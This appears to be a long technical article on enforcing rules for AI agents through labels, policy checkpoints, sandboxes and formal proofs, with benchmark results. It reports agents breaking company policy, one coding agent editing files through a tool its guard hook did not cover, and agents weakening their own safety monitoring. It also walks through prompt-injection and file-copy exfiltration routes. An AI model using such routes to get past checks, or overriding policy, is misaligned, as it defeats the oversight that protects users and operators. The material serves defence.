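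*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked example of the same weakness. A plan gives a quarantined model an email and the user's private notes, and has it draft a reply. Without labels, an instruction in the email makes the model quote the notes, and the plan sends them. With labels like CaMeL's, the draft counts as private because one of its inputs was private, so the interpreter never sends it. The proof covers every possible behaviour of the quarantined model. However, the protection works by blocking every reply, so the user would have to approve even a harmless one.

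CaMeL can't handle a request such as "Do whatever this email asks", because the steps are in the email and the planner can't revise its plan later. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this type have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with attacks hidden in the data.

Two projects extended CaMeL in 2026. CaMeLoT checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker to search all possible paths for one that breaks a rule. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, and the plan omits that step. CaMeL alone might spend a long time analysing an alert and then fail at the final step, while CaMeLoT would find the missing approval at the start and return the offending path so the planner can repair the plan.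 CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan, and CaMeL still checks rules about values that are unknown until the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. The planner writes a branching plan without seeing the screen, and a quarantined vision model reads the screenshots.

### FIDES: hiding data until the agent needs it

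FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model (the planner) chooses each step after the previous result. Before a tool's result reaches the planner, FIDES compares the result's labels with the conversation's. If a field in the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it and accept the more restrictive label for the conversation.

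Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that should read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner doesn't need the emails' wording to check for a request, so it queries the quarantined model for a yes or no and reads only that answer. An attacker can flip the answer, but one bit is too small to hold an instruction. If the answer is yes, a second query puts the meeting details in another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The attacker might still choose the time and the guests, so a stricter policy could require those arguments to be trusted too.

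With GPT-4o as the model, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack was:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered part of the loss in three settings but worsened results in the travel tasks, where the rules already allowed most of the calls and GPT-4o often misused the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

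Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. But the labels were unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, and a company can't know in advance where attacks will come from.

FIDES controls where data goes, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the airline's agent contacts a medical desk only for passengers with a certain note on file, anyone who sees it contact the desk for a passenger can infer that the passenger has that note. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every visible action after the agent has read something secret.

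Labels don't prevent poor judgement either. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables that the agent never opened. It saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password, without breaking a rule.

In the newest results for FIDES, Kolluri and colleagues count how often an agent needs a person's approval. Using o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19 because it asked only when a call failed the rules. It completed 50% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24% for the other agent.

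PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by telling the planner what the rules and labels are, which raised the share of tasks completed without approval to 59%. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes the data trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but a user who doesn't notice a hidden instruction in the email approves that instruction too. The experiments don't measure this risk because they assume that users catch such attacks.

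### PCAS: a graph of what influenced what

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports on PCAS, a policy compiler for agents that enforces rules in a language derived from Datalog. It reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the runs PCAS monitored. The compliance measure presumably includes something besides the absence of violations, such as finishing the task, because otherwise it would have reached 100%.

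PCAS appears to be an earlier version of FORGE, the system in which Palumbo and colleagues enforce their Datalog rules. FORGE doesn't change how the agent plans. It records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Labels then spread along the arrows by rules such as these:

```
Tainted(e) :- Untrusted(e).
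Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- SendsOutside(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is itself untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The second rule is recursive, so it follows a chain of dependencies of any length. The software derives HasSecret in the same way, starting from sensitive files. The last rule blocks an outgoing message only if both untrusted and secret data may have influenced it. At the airline, the agent could therefore read the hotel's confirmation and still send an outside message that doesn't draw on any private booking.

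The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. A plain list of events may show one agent sending an email after another agent read a malicious document, even though the two events are unrelated. The graph has no arrow between them. It is less precise within a single conversation, because FORGE draws an arrow to each model message from everything in the history that the model received. Unnecessary arrows can cause false blocks, but leaving out a necessary one can let an attack through.

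Palumbo and colleagues compared FIDES's rules with their own on AgentDojo. Their rules examine each action separately, checking whether the user requested the effect and whether the recipient or target came from an acceptable source. All the agents ran GPT-4o and received the user's request again after each batch of tool results. Repeating the request is itself a mild defence.

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
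|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| With FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| With FORGE's own rules | 62.5% | 0.9% |

FORGE's own rules let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks as FIDES's rules did, with about the same protection. The comparison seems to cover only FIDES's rules and not its hidden variables, so it probably understates what the full FIDES system can do. The benchmark also counted some attempted attacks that FORGE had blocked. Without those, the rates fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining attacks involved the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

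On τ²-Bench's airline tasks, which test compliance with company policy rather than resistance to injection, FORGE raised average task success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with it than without it.

### Tether: watching a command before its effects count

CaMeL and FIDES depend on knowing what each tool does with its inputs. For a shell command, nobody knows this in advance. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that finds out by running the command where it can do little harm:

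1. Tether places a disposable layer over the computer's file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes stay in the layer.
2. While the command runs, Tether records its system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network.
3. A proxy, a program between the command and the network, holds each outgoing request.
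4. Tether translates the recorded calls into abstract actions and checks them against the rules.
5. If the rules allow everything so far, the proxy forwards the request. At the end, Tether either copies the changes from the layer to the real file system or discards them.

Tether commits the changes it has checked, so it doesn't have to rerun the command, which might behave differently the second time. However, it can't undo a network request. If a command sends a permitted message and then attempts something forbidden, Tether can discard the file changes, but the message has already been sent.

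A complex command can make thousands of system calls. Tether translates them into a sequence of abstract actions, of which there are only 11 kinds. It keeps a label for each file and network address, and one for the agent that covers everything the model has read. Sistla and colleagues call the agent's label its context taint.

| Abstract actions | What they represent | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
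| `read`, `recvNet` | The model receives data from a file or the network | The agent's label is joined with the data's |
| `write`, `create` | The agent changes or makes a file | The file's content takes on the agent's label, joined with any label it already had |
| `delete` | The agent removes a file | The file's labels are reset |
| `copy`, `concatenate`, `downloadNet` | Data goes into a file without passing through the model | The file gets the label of its source, or the join of several |
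| `sendNet`, `uploadNet` | Data leaves, either from the model or from a file | None |
| `escalatePrivilege` | The agent gains administrator powers | None, but Tether records the new powers |

The agent can copy a sensitive file without being labeled sensitive, because `cp`, the usual copying command, transfers the contents between files without adding them to the model's context. If the agent prints the file on the screen, the text enters that context and the agent's label changes.

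### The same upload, allowed and then refused

In Sistla and colleagues' main example, a coding agent works with data/servers.csv, a company's inventory of servers, which has the label Sensitive. Everything else is Public, including a status report. A simplified rule permits uploads only of Public files. The agent proposes three commands:

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
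|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report to api.github.com | `uploadNet` | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | `copy` | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report to api.github.com | `uploadNet` | Sensitive | refuse | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check on the text alone would have to allow both or refuse both. Tether distinguishes them because the copy changed the report's label.

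The agent could try to hide the connection by copying the inventory to a temporary file, then copying that file over the report. Each copy passes the label on, so the same rule still blocks the upload. If the agent then copies a public template over the report, the report's label goes back to Public, and the rule allows the upload again.

AWS's Dogwood, which checks rules against a log of earlier calls, has trouble with chains of file copies. Its rules can't refer to themselves as Datalog's can, so someone must write a pattern for each possible sequence of copy commands. With three commands that can copy a file and chains of up to four copies, that makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and none of them would match a chain of five. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a new report copied from the public template.

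A fuller version of Tether's upload rule joins the file's label with the agent's own. If the agent has printed the inventory on the screen, it can no longer upload even an untouched public report to GitHub. The rule is this strict because the model writes the upload command and could slip a line of the inventory into the web address. An agent that must both check the inventory and publish reports should therefore use a script that examines the file without showing its contents to the model.

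The outcome depends on whether someone has already labelled the inventory. Tether assigns its initial labels by matching patterns in file names. For example, it labels any path ending in `/id_rsa`, a common name for a private key, as Secret. The agent at PocketOS found its token in an unrelated file, which could easily have been absent from a list of typical credential files.

### Why the translation must overestimate

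System calls show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not what it computed in between. Suppose one script reads the inventory and writes a full copy to notes.txt, while another reads it and writes only today's date. In both cases, the system calls show a read of the inventory followed by a write to notes.txt. No general method can recover the exact data flow from such a record, so Tether assumes that everything a program has read may affect everything it writes afterwards. It therefore marks both versions of notes.txt as Sensitive, although the date is harmless.

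This is called over-approximation. It can cause false blocks by assuming a flow that didn't happen, but Tether accepts them because missing a real flow could let a secret out under a Public label. FIDES does the same when it labels a model's answer as if it drew on everything in the conversation.

A search through all files is the most awkward case. The command `grep -r timeout /` looks for the word "timeout" in every file on the computer:

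1. The search program opens and reads every file it is allowed to, including private keys and the inventory.
2. It finds the word in two public configuration files and prints those lines.
3. The output goes to the model, so Tether records a `read` for every file the program opened.
4. The join of all their labels is Secret, although the model has seen only two harmless lines.

If the rules forbid the agent to read secrets, Tether refuses the search. If they only limit what an agent may do after reading secrets, Tether allows the search but blocks later uploads or changes to protected files. Reads of this kind accounted for 17 of the 74 false blocks in Sistla and colleagues' tests. An agent can avoid many of them by searching only the project folder.

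Tether ignores a few reads that would otherwise cause constant trouble, such as those of the standard system files that nearly every program opens when it starts. Each exception has to be safe, because the rules apply only to actions the translation reports. Sistla and colleagues proved properties of the rules mathematically, but they could only test the translation, by running many generated commands through it.

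### Effects that Tether does not follow

The current version of Tether stops tracing when the main command ends. If the command starts a background process that uploads a file an hour later, Tether can't trace the upload. It does pause any process that is still running when its command ends, and a policy can refuse to let that process continue. Refusing every such process is safe but inconvenient for a developer whose agent needs to keep a test server running.

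Databases are a larger gap. If a script copies the inventory into a PostgreSQL table and another script reads it back, the system calls show only that both scripts exchanged data with a database server. Tether doesn't interpret the queries, so it can't carry the Sensitive label from one row to another. Discarding a disposable copy of the file system also can't undo a change on a remote server. Here, too, the policy can block the connection.

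An airline can't do that, since its support agent exists to change records in a database. Typed tools suit an airline better, because the software behind each tool can identify the booking it reads and label the result with that booking's permitted readers. Tether is meant for coding agents, which mostly work on files and need too many different commands for anyone to write a tool for each.

Programs can also move data through memory they share, or through a Linux feature called io_uring, without making the usual calls to read and write. Tether blocks both. Its prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests, so with a real website it can identify the destination but can't inspect the request's contents. If an agent makes a malicious change to a file it is allowed to edit, the system calls look the same as they would for a useful change.

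## Testing the rules and the checkpoint before relying on them

A checkpoint can fail without producing an error message. If somebody accidentally deletes a condition, or a new tool skips the check, the agent keeps cancelling tickets. The airline therefore has to test for these faults, and the policy is the easiest place to start because it can be tested without a running agent.

### Comparing a changed policy with the old one

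Suppose the airline's agent can issue vouchers of up to 200 dollars on its own and up to 500 dollars with a supervisor's approval. The airline wants to lower the first limit to 150 dollars, and somebody edits the two rules:

```
Old:  allow if amount <= 200
      allow if amount <= 500 and supervisor_approved

New:  allow if amount <= 150
      allow if supervisor_approved
```

The second rule no longer has its 500-dollar limit, and a few hand-picked tests could easily miss this. Under the new policy, a 100-dollar voucher passes, a 180-dollar voucher without approval fails, and a 400-dollar voucher with approval passes, all as intended.

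A test for policy containment covers every possible request. The new policy passes if the old one also allows everything that the new one allows. To find out, a program asks an SMT solver for a counterexample, a request *r* that satisfies

new(*r*) ∧ ¬old(*r*)

When the checkpoint uses a solver at run time, it gives the solver a particular action. In this test, the amount and the approval are both unknown, and the solver searches for values that make the formula true. It might return an approved voucher for 501 dollars, which reveals the missing limit. Once the airline restores the limit, no values satisfy the formula, which proves that the new policy allows nothing the old one forbade.

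Swapping the two policies in the query finds actions that the old policy allowed and the new one forbids. The solver might return the example of a 180-dollar voucher issued without approval. The airline meant to forbid this, but the same query would also find a permission that somebody had removed by mistake.

The test misses any fault that the new policy shares with the one it is compared against. For example, if the old policy let customers cancel flown tickets, a new policy that also allowed this would pass. If a company compares each version only with the previous one, every approved exception also becomes part of the next baseline, so permissions can grow step by step.

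A fixed upper limit on permissions prevents that drift. NVIDIA (2026) describes one in OpenShell, its open-source system for running agents in restricted environments. OpenShell's policy prover checks whether an agent's permissions stay within a limit the organisation sets. According to NVIDIA, the check includes access through connected service providers. If a coding agent may only read from GitHub and a proposed change would also let it post there, the prover can identify a specific action that exceeds the limit, so a reviewer doesn't have to search a long configuration file for it.

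Long-running agents make such a tool more useful because they may need new permissions partway through a task. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies the method to these changes, with AWS's earlier proofs about its cloud access policies as a precedent. A prover of this kind should reject any policy containing a type of rule it can't interpret. If it skipped a prohibition in the ceiling, it would overestimate what the ceiling allows and could approve permissions that exceed it.

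*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons why OpenShell is adopting Cedar, AWS's policy language. Cedar is an open standard, it could later support rules about earlier actions, and comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning a program can always reach the right answer. No program can do that for policies written in a general programming language, such as CaMeL's Python functions. Raman lists the prover as future work, so the existing one probably can't read Cedar policies yet. The current tools for analysing Cedar also don't work on rules about earlier actions, so the second and third reasons conflict.

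Branscombe (2026), in *Cedar*, calls the engine that evaluates these policies formally verified. The proofs apply to a specification written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A faster engine makes the actual decisions, and the evidence that it matches the specification comes from tests. Its developers send the same requests to both and compare the answers, and a program can run a great many of these tests.

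Sistla and colleagues point out that the analyses for Cedar and OpenShell check one action at a time. So if the ceiling permits each step, these analyses can't rule out the earlier trick of copying the sensitive inventory over the status report and then uploading the report.

### Proofs about sequences of any length

Tether, which runs shell commands in a disposable layer and translates their effects into abstract actions, includes a method for proving properties of whole sequences of those actions. Its experiments use a policy with 24 rules, of which seven govern reading secrets and moving data between files, six protect system files, ten concern the network and one concerns administrator powers. The policy allows actions by default, so any case its writers forgot would be a gap.

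Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps by proving seven invariants in Lean. An invariant is a property that must hold throughout every permitted sequence of actions. In the table, "restricted data" means anything sensitive, secret or untrusted.

| Invariant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | An agent that starts without secret data never receives any |
| No tainted escalation | An agent that has seen restricted data can't gain administrator powers |
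| System integrity | The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | After seeing restricted data, the agent can't change even most of those exceptions |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | No data goes to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent can contact only those, the local network and the application's services |

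The first invariant shows how such a proof works. Tether's confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let *c*₀ be the agent's label at the start and *c*′ its label after any number of allowed actions. The invariant requires that

*c*₀ ⊑ Sensitive ⟹ *c*′ ⊑ Sensitive

The arrow ⟹ means "implies". The proof is by induction, so it only has to show that no single action can raise the label from Sensitive or below to Secret:

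- **Reading a file.** The agent's label becomes the join of its old label and the file's. A rule allows the read only if the file's label is at most Sensitive, and the join of two such labels is also at most Sensitive.
- **Receiving data from the network.** A second rule imposes the same condition on the source, so the same argument applies.
- **Any other action.** None of the other nine abstract actions changes the agent's label.
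- **A refused action.** It doesn't run, and all labels stay as they were.

Deleting the network rule would make the proof fail at the second point. A counterexample would need only one action, in which the agent receives a reply from a server with the label Secret.

So far the argument concerns only labels. If copying a file lost its label, the agent could read a copy of a secret while its own label stayed low. The second half of the invariant therefore traces the data itself. It requires that no item *o* that starts with the label Secret flows into the agent, written ¬(*o* ⇝ agent).

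Sistla and colleagues have a language model write the proofs, which is safe because Lean checks each one with its own small program, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. If the model can't find a proof, it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the forbidden state. The search is limited, so it can also end without an answer.

They also proved four properties of the policy language, which hold for every policy written in it. Adding a permissive rule can't undo a prohibition, changing the order of the rules has no effect, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. Finally, a policy that names another policy as a requirement can never allow more than the required one does, so no solver is needed to check containment.

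All seven invariants forbid something, so a policy that refused every action would satisfy them all. The airline also needs a list of actions the policy must allow, such as cancelling ticket 204 after user 17 has clicked "confirm".

### Checking the translation from real actions

Tether's proofs don't cover the translation of real commands into abstract actions. If a script copies the inventory and Tether fails to record a `copy`, the copy keeps its Public label and even a correct policy allows the upload. Tether's guarantee also relies on parts that nobody has proved correct, including the operating system, the program that traces system calls and the proxy.

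Sistla and colleagues test the translation by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. The difficulty with random shell scripts is knowing the right answer for each one. Their method starts from the answer and generates the script:

1. A generator draws a diagram of data moving between labelled files. For example, the inventory goes to a temporary file, and from there to a report that the script then tries to upload.
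2. A program turns the diagram directly into abstract actions. The policy engine evaluates these and produces the reference verdict, in this case a refusal.
3. Another program turns each arrow of the diagram into a real command, choosing at random among many ways of moving data. One arrow might become an ordinary copy, another a chain of three programs that pass the text along, and a third a direct transfer inside the operating system.
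4. Tether runs the resulting script, infers the abstract actions from what it observes, and evaluates them under the same policy.
5. The test compares the two verdicts and the final labels.

If Tether allows an upload that the reference verdict refuses, it has missed a flow of data. If it refuses an upload that the reference verdict allows, it has over-approximated the flow, which only causes a false block. The policy must include rules that depend on the labels, because if it allowed every upload, the verdicts would match even if Tether had lost every label.

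Fuzzing can find faults only in mechanisms its generator covers. Sistla and colleagues therefore also had an agent try to get past Tether, and fixed the gaps it found. When a rule-based system fails such a test, engineers can usually trace the failure to a specific cause, repair it, and keep the failed case as a permanent test. Changing a judge model's prompt gives less assurance, because the model may still fail on a similar input.

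Typed tools need the same kind of test, because the description of a tool's effects may be wrong. The airline's rules assume that `cancel_ticket(204)` cancels one ticket and adds 180 dollars to the day's refunds. A test can run the tool on a copy of the booking database and compare all the records before and after. The test should use many generated bookings, including group bookings, tickets paid for with vouchers and trips with a hotel attached. If cancelling one ticket in a group booking also cancels the others, the symbolic layer has been checking a different action from the one the tool performs.

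### Looking for a way around the checkpoint

Rules and translations matter only if every action reaches them. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes how easily an action can bypass a check. Eisele wanted a coding agent to change some Java files but leave the application's configuration alone, and added a hook, a small program that runs before a tool and can block it. The agent made the requested change and its test passed, but the log showed that the hook had never run. It covered the tool `write_file`, not `apply_diff`, which the agent had used. The edits were harmless, so the fault was visible only in the log.

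Eisele extended the hook to all four of the agent's editing tools, and it immediately blocked a permitted edit. The hook looked for the arguments under the name given in the documentation, but the software didn't use that name. Because the hook refused whatever it couldn't read, the mismatch didn't let an unchecked edit through. A third problem was that a path in a permitted folder can be a link to a file elsewhere, so the hook has to find the real destination before it applies the rule.

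One way to find such gaps is to compare two logs. The booking database records every change made through the agent's account, and the symbolic layer records every approval. A change without a matching approval got around the checkpoint, whichever tool made it. The airline can run this comparison every day, but it finds a gap only after something has used it, so the builder should also try the likely routes in advance:

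| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Call each tool with one forbidden argument, such as ticket 305 for cancellations | refusal every time |
| Have a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts, propose the same calls | refusal every time |
| Have two sub-agents request refunds for user 17 | both count toward the same daily limit |
| Try to reach the booking database directly from the agent's environment | no connection |
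| Stop the symbolic layer, then propose `cancel_ticket(204)` | the call fails |
| Try to change a rule, the refund total or the log from the agent's environment | the change fails and somebody gets an alert |

The airline should repeat these tests whenever it adds or updates a tool. It can also refuse to deploy any tool that has no test.

Keeping passwords and tokens away from the agent makes the checkpoint much harder to bypass. In OpenShell, a separate supervisor holds the real credentials, and NVIDIA states that the supervisor inserts them into a request only after the request has passed its checks. An agent that finds another way onto the network then has no credentials to log in with. This works only if the agent can't reach other credentials, like the token that the PocketOS agent found, so the tests should include a search of the agent's environment for stray credentials.

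The last row of the table concerns tampering. Eisele's hook and its settings are in the project folder, and the hook doesn't cover shell commands, so a shell command could presumably rewrite the check. OpenShell runs its supervisor outside the agent's environment. Tampering can happen without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

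Trying a few arguments for each tool leaves most possible calls untested. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) instead models the AI as a source that may produce any typed action, and requires a proof that the software around it enforces the policy in every case. "Containment" here means keeping an AI within limits, not comparing policies. The proof holds regardless of how the model was trained, but it covers only effects produced through the listed typed actions, so the builder still has to look for other routes.

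### Replaying past sessions in record-only mode

A checkpoint that passes all these tests may still refuse too many ordinary requests. To check for this, the airline can run the symbolic layer in record-only mode, where it evaluates each proposal and logs its decision but blocks nothing. The airline can do this alongside the live agent for a few weeks, or use the logs of past sessions as input. Any refusal in a session without a problem may be a false block.

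A replay needs the facts as they were at the time. If user 17 cancelled ticket 204 in April, today's database lists it as cancelled, and a check against that database would refuse a call that was correct in April. Sistla and colleagues rebuilt the environment of each task and replayed recorded sessions of coding agents step by step. They left out sessions that they couldn't replay to the end or that relied on outside services they couldn't imitate. An airline that leaves out such sessions may get too favourable a result, since rules probably misfire more often in sessions with unusual services.

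In record-only mode, the symbolic layer must also keep accurate records of actions it would have refused. Suppose user 17 gets three refunds of 180 dollars in one day. The layer logs a refusal for the third, but the airline still pays it. The layer must then store a total of 540 dollars, even though that breaks its rule. Every later refund that day will produce another refusal, so the airline should count affected sessions as well as refusals.

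A replay can estimate how often the checkpoint would interfere, but not how many tasks the agent would still complete, because it doesn't show what the model would have done after a refusal. The model might have explained the limit and offered to cancel the third ticket the next day, or it might have given up.

Someone also has to judge each refusal. Of the 74 harmless sessions that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files the task hadn't asked for, and another seven involved contacting hosts the task hadn't listed. Sistla and colleagues count all of these as false positives but argue that Tether was right to flag them. Strictly, a false block stops an action that was both harmless and necessary, so their count probably overstates the problem.

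A small sample can miss false blocks. If the airline replays 300 representative sessions and finds none, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain no false blocks. Even a low rate of false blocks can matter, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions contain a violation, and that the checkpoint stops all ten but also blocks 2% of the rest. Staff would then deal with about 200 false blocks, or 20 for every violation.

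The result also depends on which sessions the airline used to write the rules. If the airline adds an exception for every false block in its sample, replaying that sample will show no false blocks. At the extreme, a policy that allowed only the actions in the sample would get a perfect score but block most new customers.

The airline should therefore set some sessions aside. It could adjust the rules on sessions from January to March, then score the finished policy once on the April sessions. Splitting by date keeps all the calls of one session in the same set and tests the policy on later requests, as in real use. If the airline changes a rule because of the April result, it needs new sessions for the next score.

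Sistla and colleagues had a language model propose rules for Tether's policy. They ran each version on traces from the benchmarks and checked the seven invariants in Lean, and the model revised the rules until the invariants held and the policy no longer blocked too many harmless sessions. Because the invariants had to hold, the model couldn't reduce false blocks by giving up those seven protections. The team set the labels and permitted hosts from each task's description, without using information about the attacks. But they don't describe holding back any traces for a final test, so Tether would probably block more harmless sessions on new tasks than it did on the benchmarks.

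## How much it prevents and what it costs

A checkpoint that blocks cancel_ticket(410) prevents harm only if the agent would otherwise have made that call, so its benefit depends on how often the agent breaks the rules without it. The downside depends on what happens to the customer's task after a call is blocked, and on how many harmless calls the checkpoint blocks.

### The experiment on three benchmarks

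Hong and colleagues measured violations and completed tasks on the three benchmarks whose policies they had turned into rules. The airline benchmark has 50 tasks from a corrected version of τ²-Bench, and some of its customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The in-car assistant benchmark has 100 tasks, and the medical-records benchmark has 300. A second language model played the user. In the runs without the checkpoint, the agent had the same policy in its prompt, and the researchers recorded violations without blocking them.

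| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no checkpoint | Success without checkpoint | Success with checkpoint | Is the gain significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0.36 | 0.48 | no (p = 0.18) |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.70 | no (p = 1.00) |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.72 | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 0.59 | 0.67 | yes (p < 0.01) |

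With the checkpoint, violations fell to zero in every row, which was guaranteed because the same checks define violations and block them. The rates without the checkpoint are more informative. GPT-5's 20% on the airline tasks may be too low, since Hong and colleagues couldn't classify another 10% of those runs.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the checkpoint had no effect on success. With the checkpoint, GPT-4o completed 24 airline tasks instead of 18, and GPT-5 completed 35 instead of 34. Both changes could easily be chance. On the medical tasks, the gain is significant only against an agent with the same eight specific tools. The agent with the checkpoint scored 0.67, which is not significantly better than the 0.64 scored by an agent with generic web tools (p = 0.27).

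Other experiments also suggest that gains in completed tasks are uncertain. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested checks of this kind on τ²-Bench and found no significant effect. In the household simulator of Bui and colleagues, the clear gain was for the simplest planner, which proposed the most faulty steps. It seems that a well-designed checkpoint needn't reduce the number of completed tasks, but whether it increases the number probably depends on how many mistakes the agent makes without it.

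### Violations counted by a separate standard

The in-car benchmark has its own policy-following score, based partly on a language model's judgement. With the checkpoint, this score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. Researchers need a measure like this, which doesn't use the checkpoint's own rules, to find out how much a checkpoint prevents.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used such a measure in *NOMOS*. Their software automatically compiles a written policy into rules, and they scored the agent's calls against a separate reference encoding of the policy. They counted only calls that change data. The agent used an open model with 26 billion parameters.

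| τ²-Bench tasks | Calls that broke the reference rules, no checkpoint | With checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline's high starting rate depends on a strict reading of the customer-confirmation rule. If one approval can cover a batch of calls, the rate is 36.8%. With the checkpoint, the airline agent made a third as many changes, yet it was significantly more likely to complete the same task in all of two, three or four attempts. This is possible because some customers in the benchmark ask for things they aren't entitled to, and the agent should then leave the booking unchanged.

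*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. Its checkpoint enforces rules for τ²-Bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, using 45 rules and 583 lines of code to cover 43 tools. A model drafted the rules and people then reviewed them. A separate judge model flagged a violation in 9.7% of runs without the checkpoint and in 6.5% with the version that explains its refusals. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's errors. For example, it flagged the agent for switching on roaming for customers who really were abroad. Other flags concerned requirements that the rules left out.

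The number of refused calls is a poor measure of the harm a checkpoint prevents. Sankar and colleagues' checkpoint stopped 1,702 calls in 2,780 runs. In 1,390 runs without it, at least 33 forbidden calls went through and changed data. Many of the refused calls were repeated attempts. Another 551 were invalid, mostly because the agent tried to use tools on the customer's phone, and would probably have failed anyway.

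### How often newer models break stated rules

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, so current models may violate rules less often than they did. The 33 forbidden calls in Sankar and colleagues' test came from 28 runs, or 2% of all runs, although the models were small. That 2% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 20%, because Hong and colleagues also counted forbidden calls that the tool might have rejected.

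*The Agent Knew* (2026) tested three open models on the airline tasks. The violation rate was between 20% and 35% for gpt-oss, depending on the setup, and at most 10% for Gemma-4. Qwen3.8 had no violations. In two thirds of its forbidden cancellations, gpt-oss had never looked up the reservation. When the researchers showed the agents the policy's decision, the agents acted against it in only one of 95 cases. These models mostly break rules because they don't check the facts, which a program can correct by looking up the reservation before every cancellation.

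Longer policies are harder to follow. In July 2026 Surge AI published HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark in which agents do office work under a long company handbook. Each task changes the handbook's rules and thresholds, so a model can't rely on having seen them before. *HANDBOOK.md and the Policy Compliance Gap* (2026) reports results for 30 model configurations from 11 providers. The best, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials. An agent passes a trial only if it meets every criterion, so a failure may reflect incomplete work rather than a broken rule. But Notes by Lex's *llm agents do not reliably follow company policies* describes failures in which agents did break the rules, for example by letting an urgent request from someone who sounds important override the handbook.

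Telling agents to obey the law also has a limited effect. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, with 70% for the best model. These tests used models from around mid-2026 or smaller open ones, and the strongest current models may do better. But even a low violation rate matters when an agent handles many conversations. An airline's agent that broke a rule in 2% of its 10,000 daily conversations would do so 200 times a day.

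### What an agent does after a refusal

A checkpoint can correctly refuse a call even when the customer's request is achievable. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an airline task in which the agent must upgrade a basic-economy reservation before it can change the flights. The agent tried to change the flights first, and the checkpoint refused. The same call would have passed after the upgrade. If the refusal doesn't identify the fare class as the problem, the agent has to guess what to fix.

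Hong and colleagues suggest, from reading the transcripts, that such recoveries explain their higher success rates, but they didn't test this by withholding the reasons. Sankar and colleagues did test it, using one set of runs in which the agent learned only that a refused call hadn't run, and another in which it also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint.

| | No checkpoint | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
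|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that later ran properly | | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

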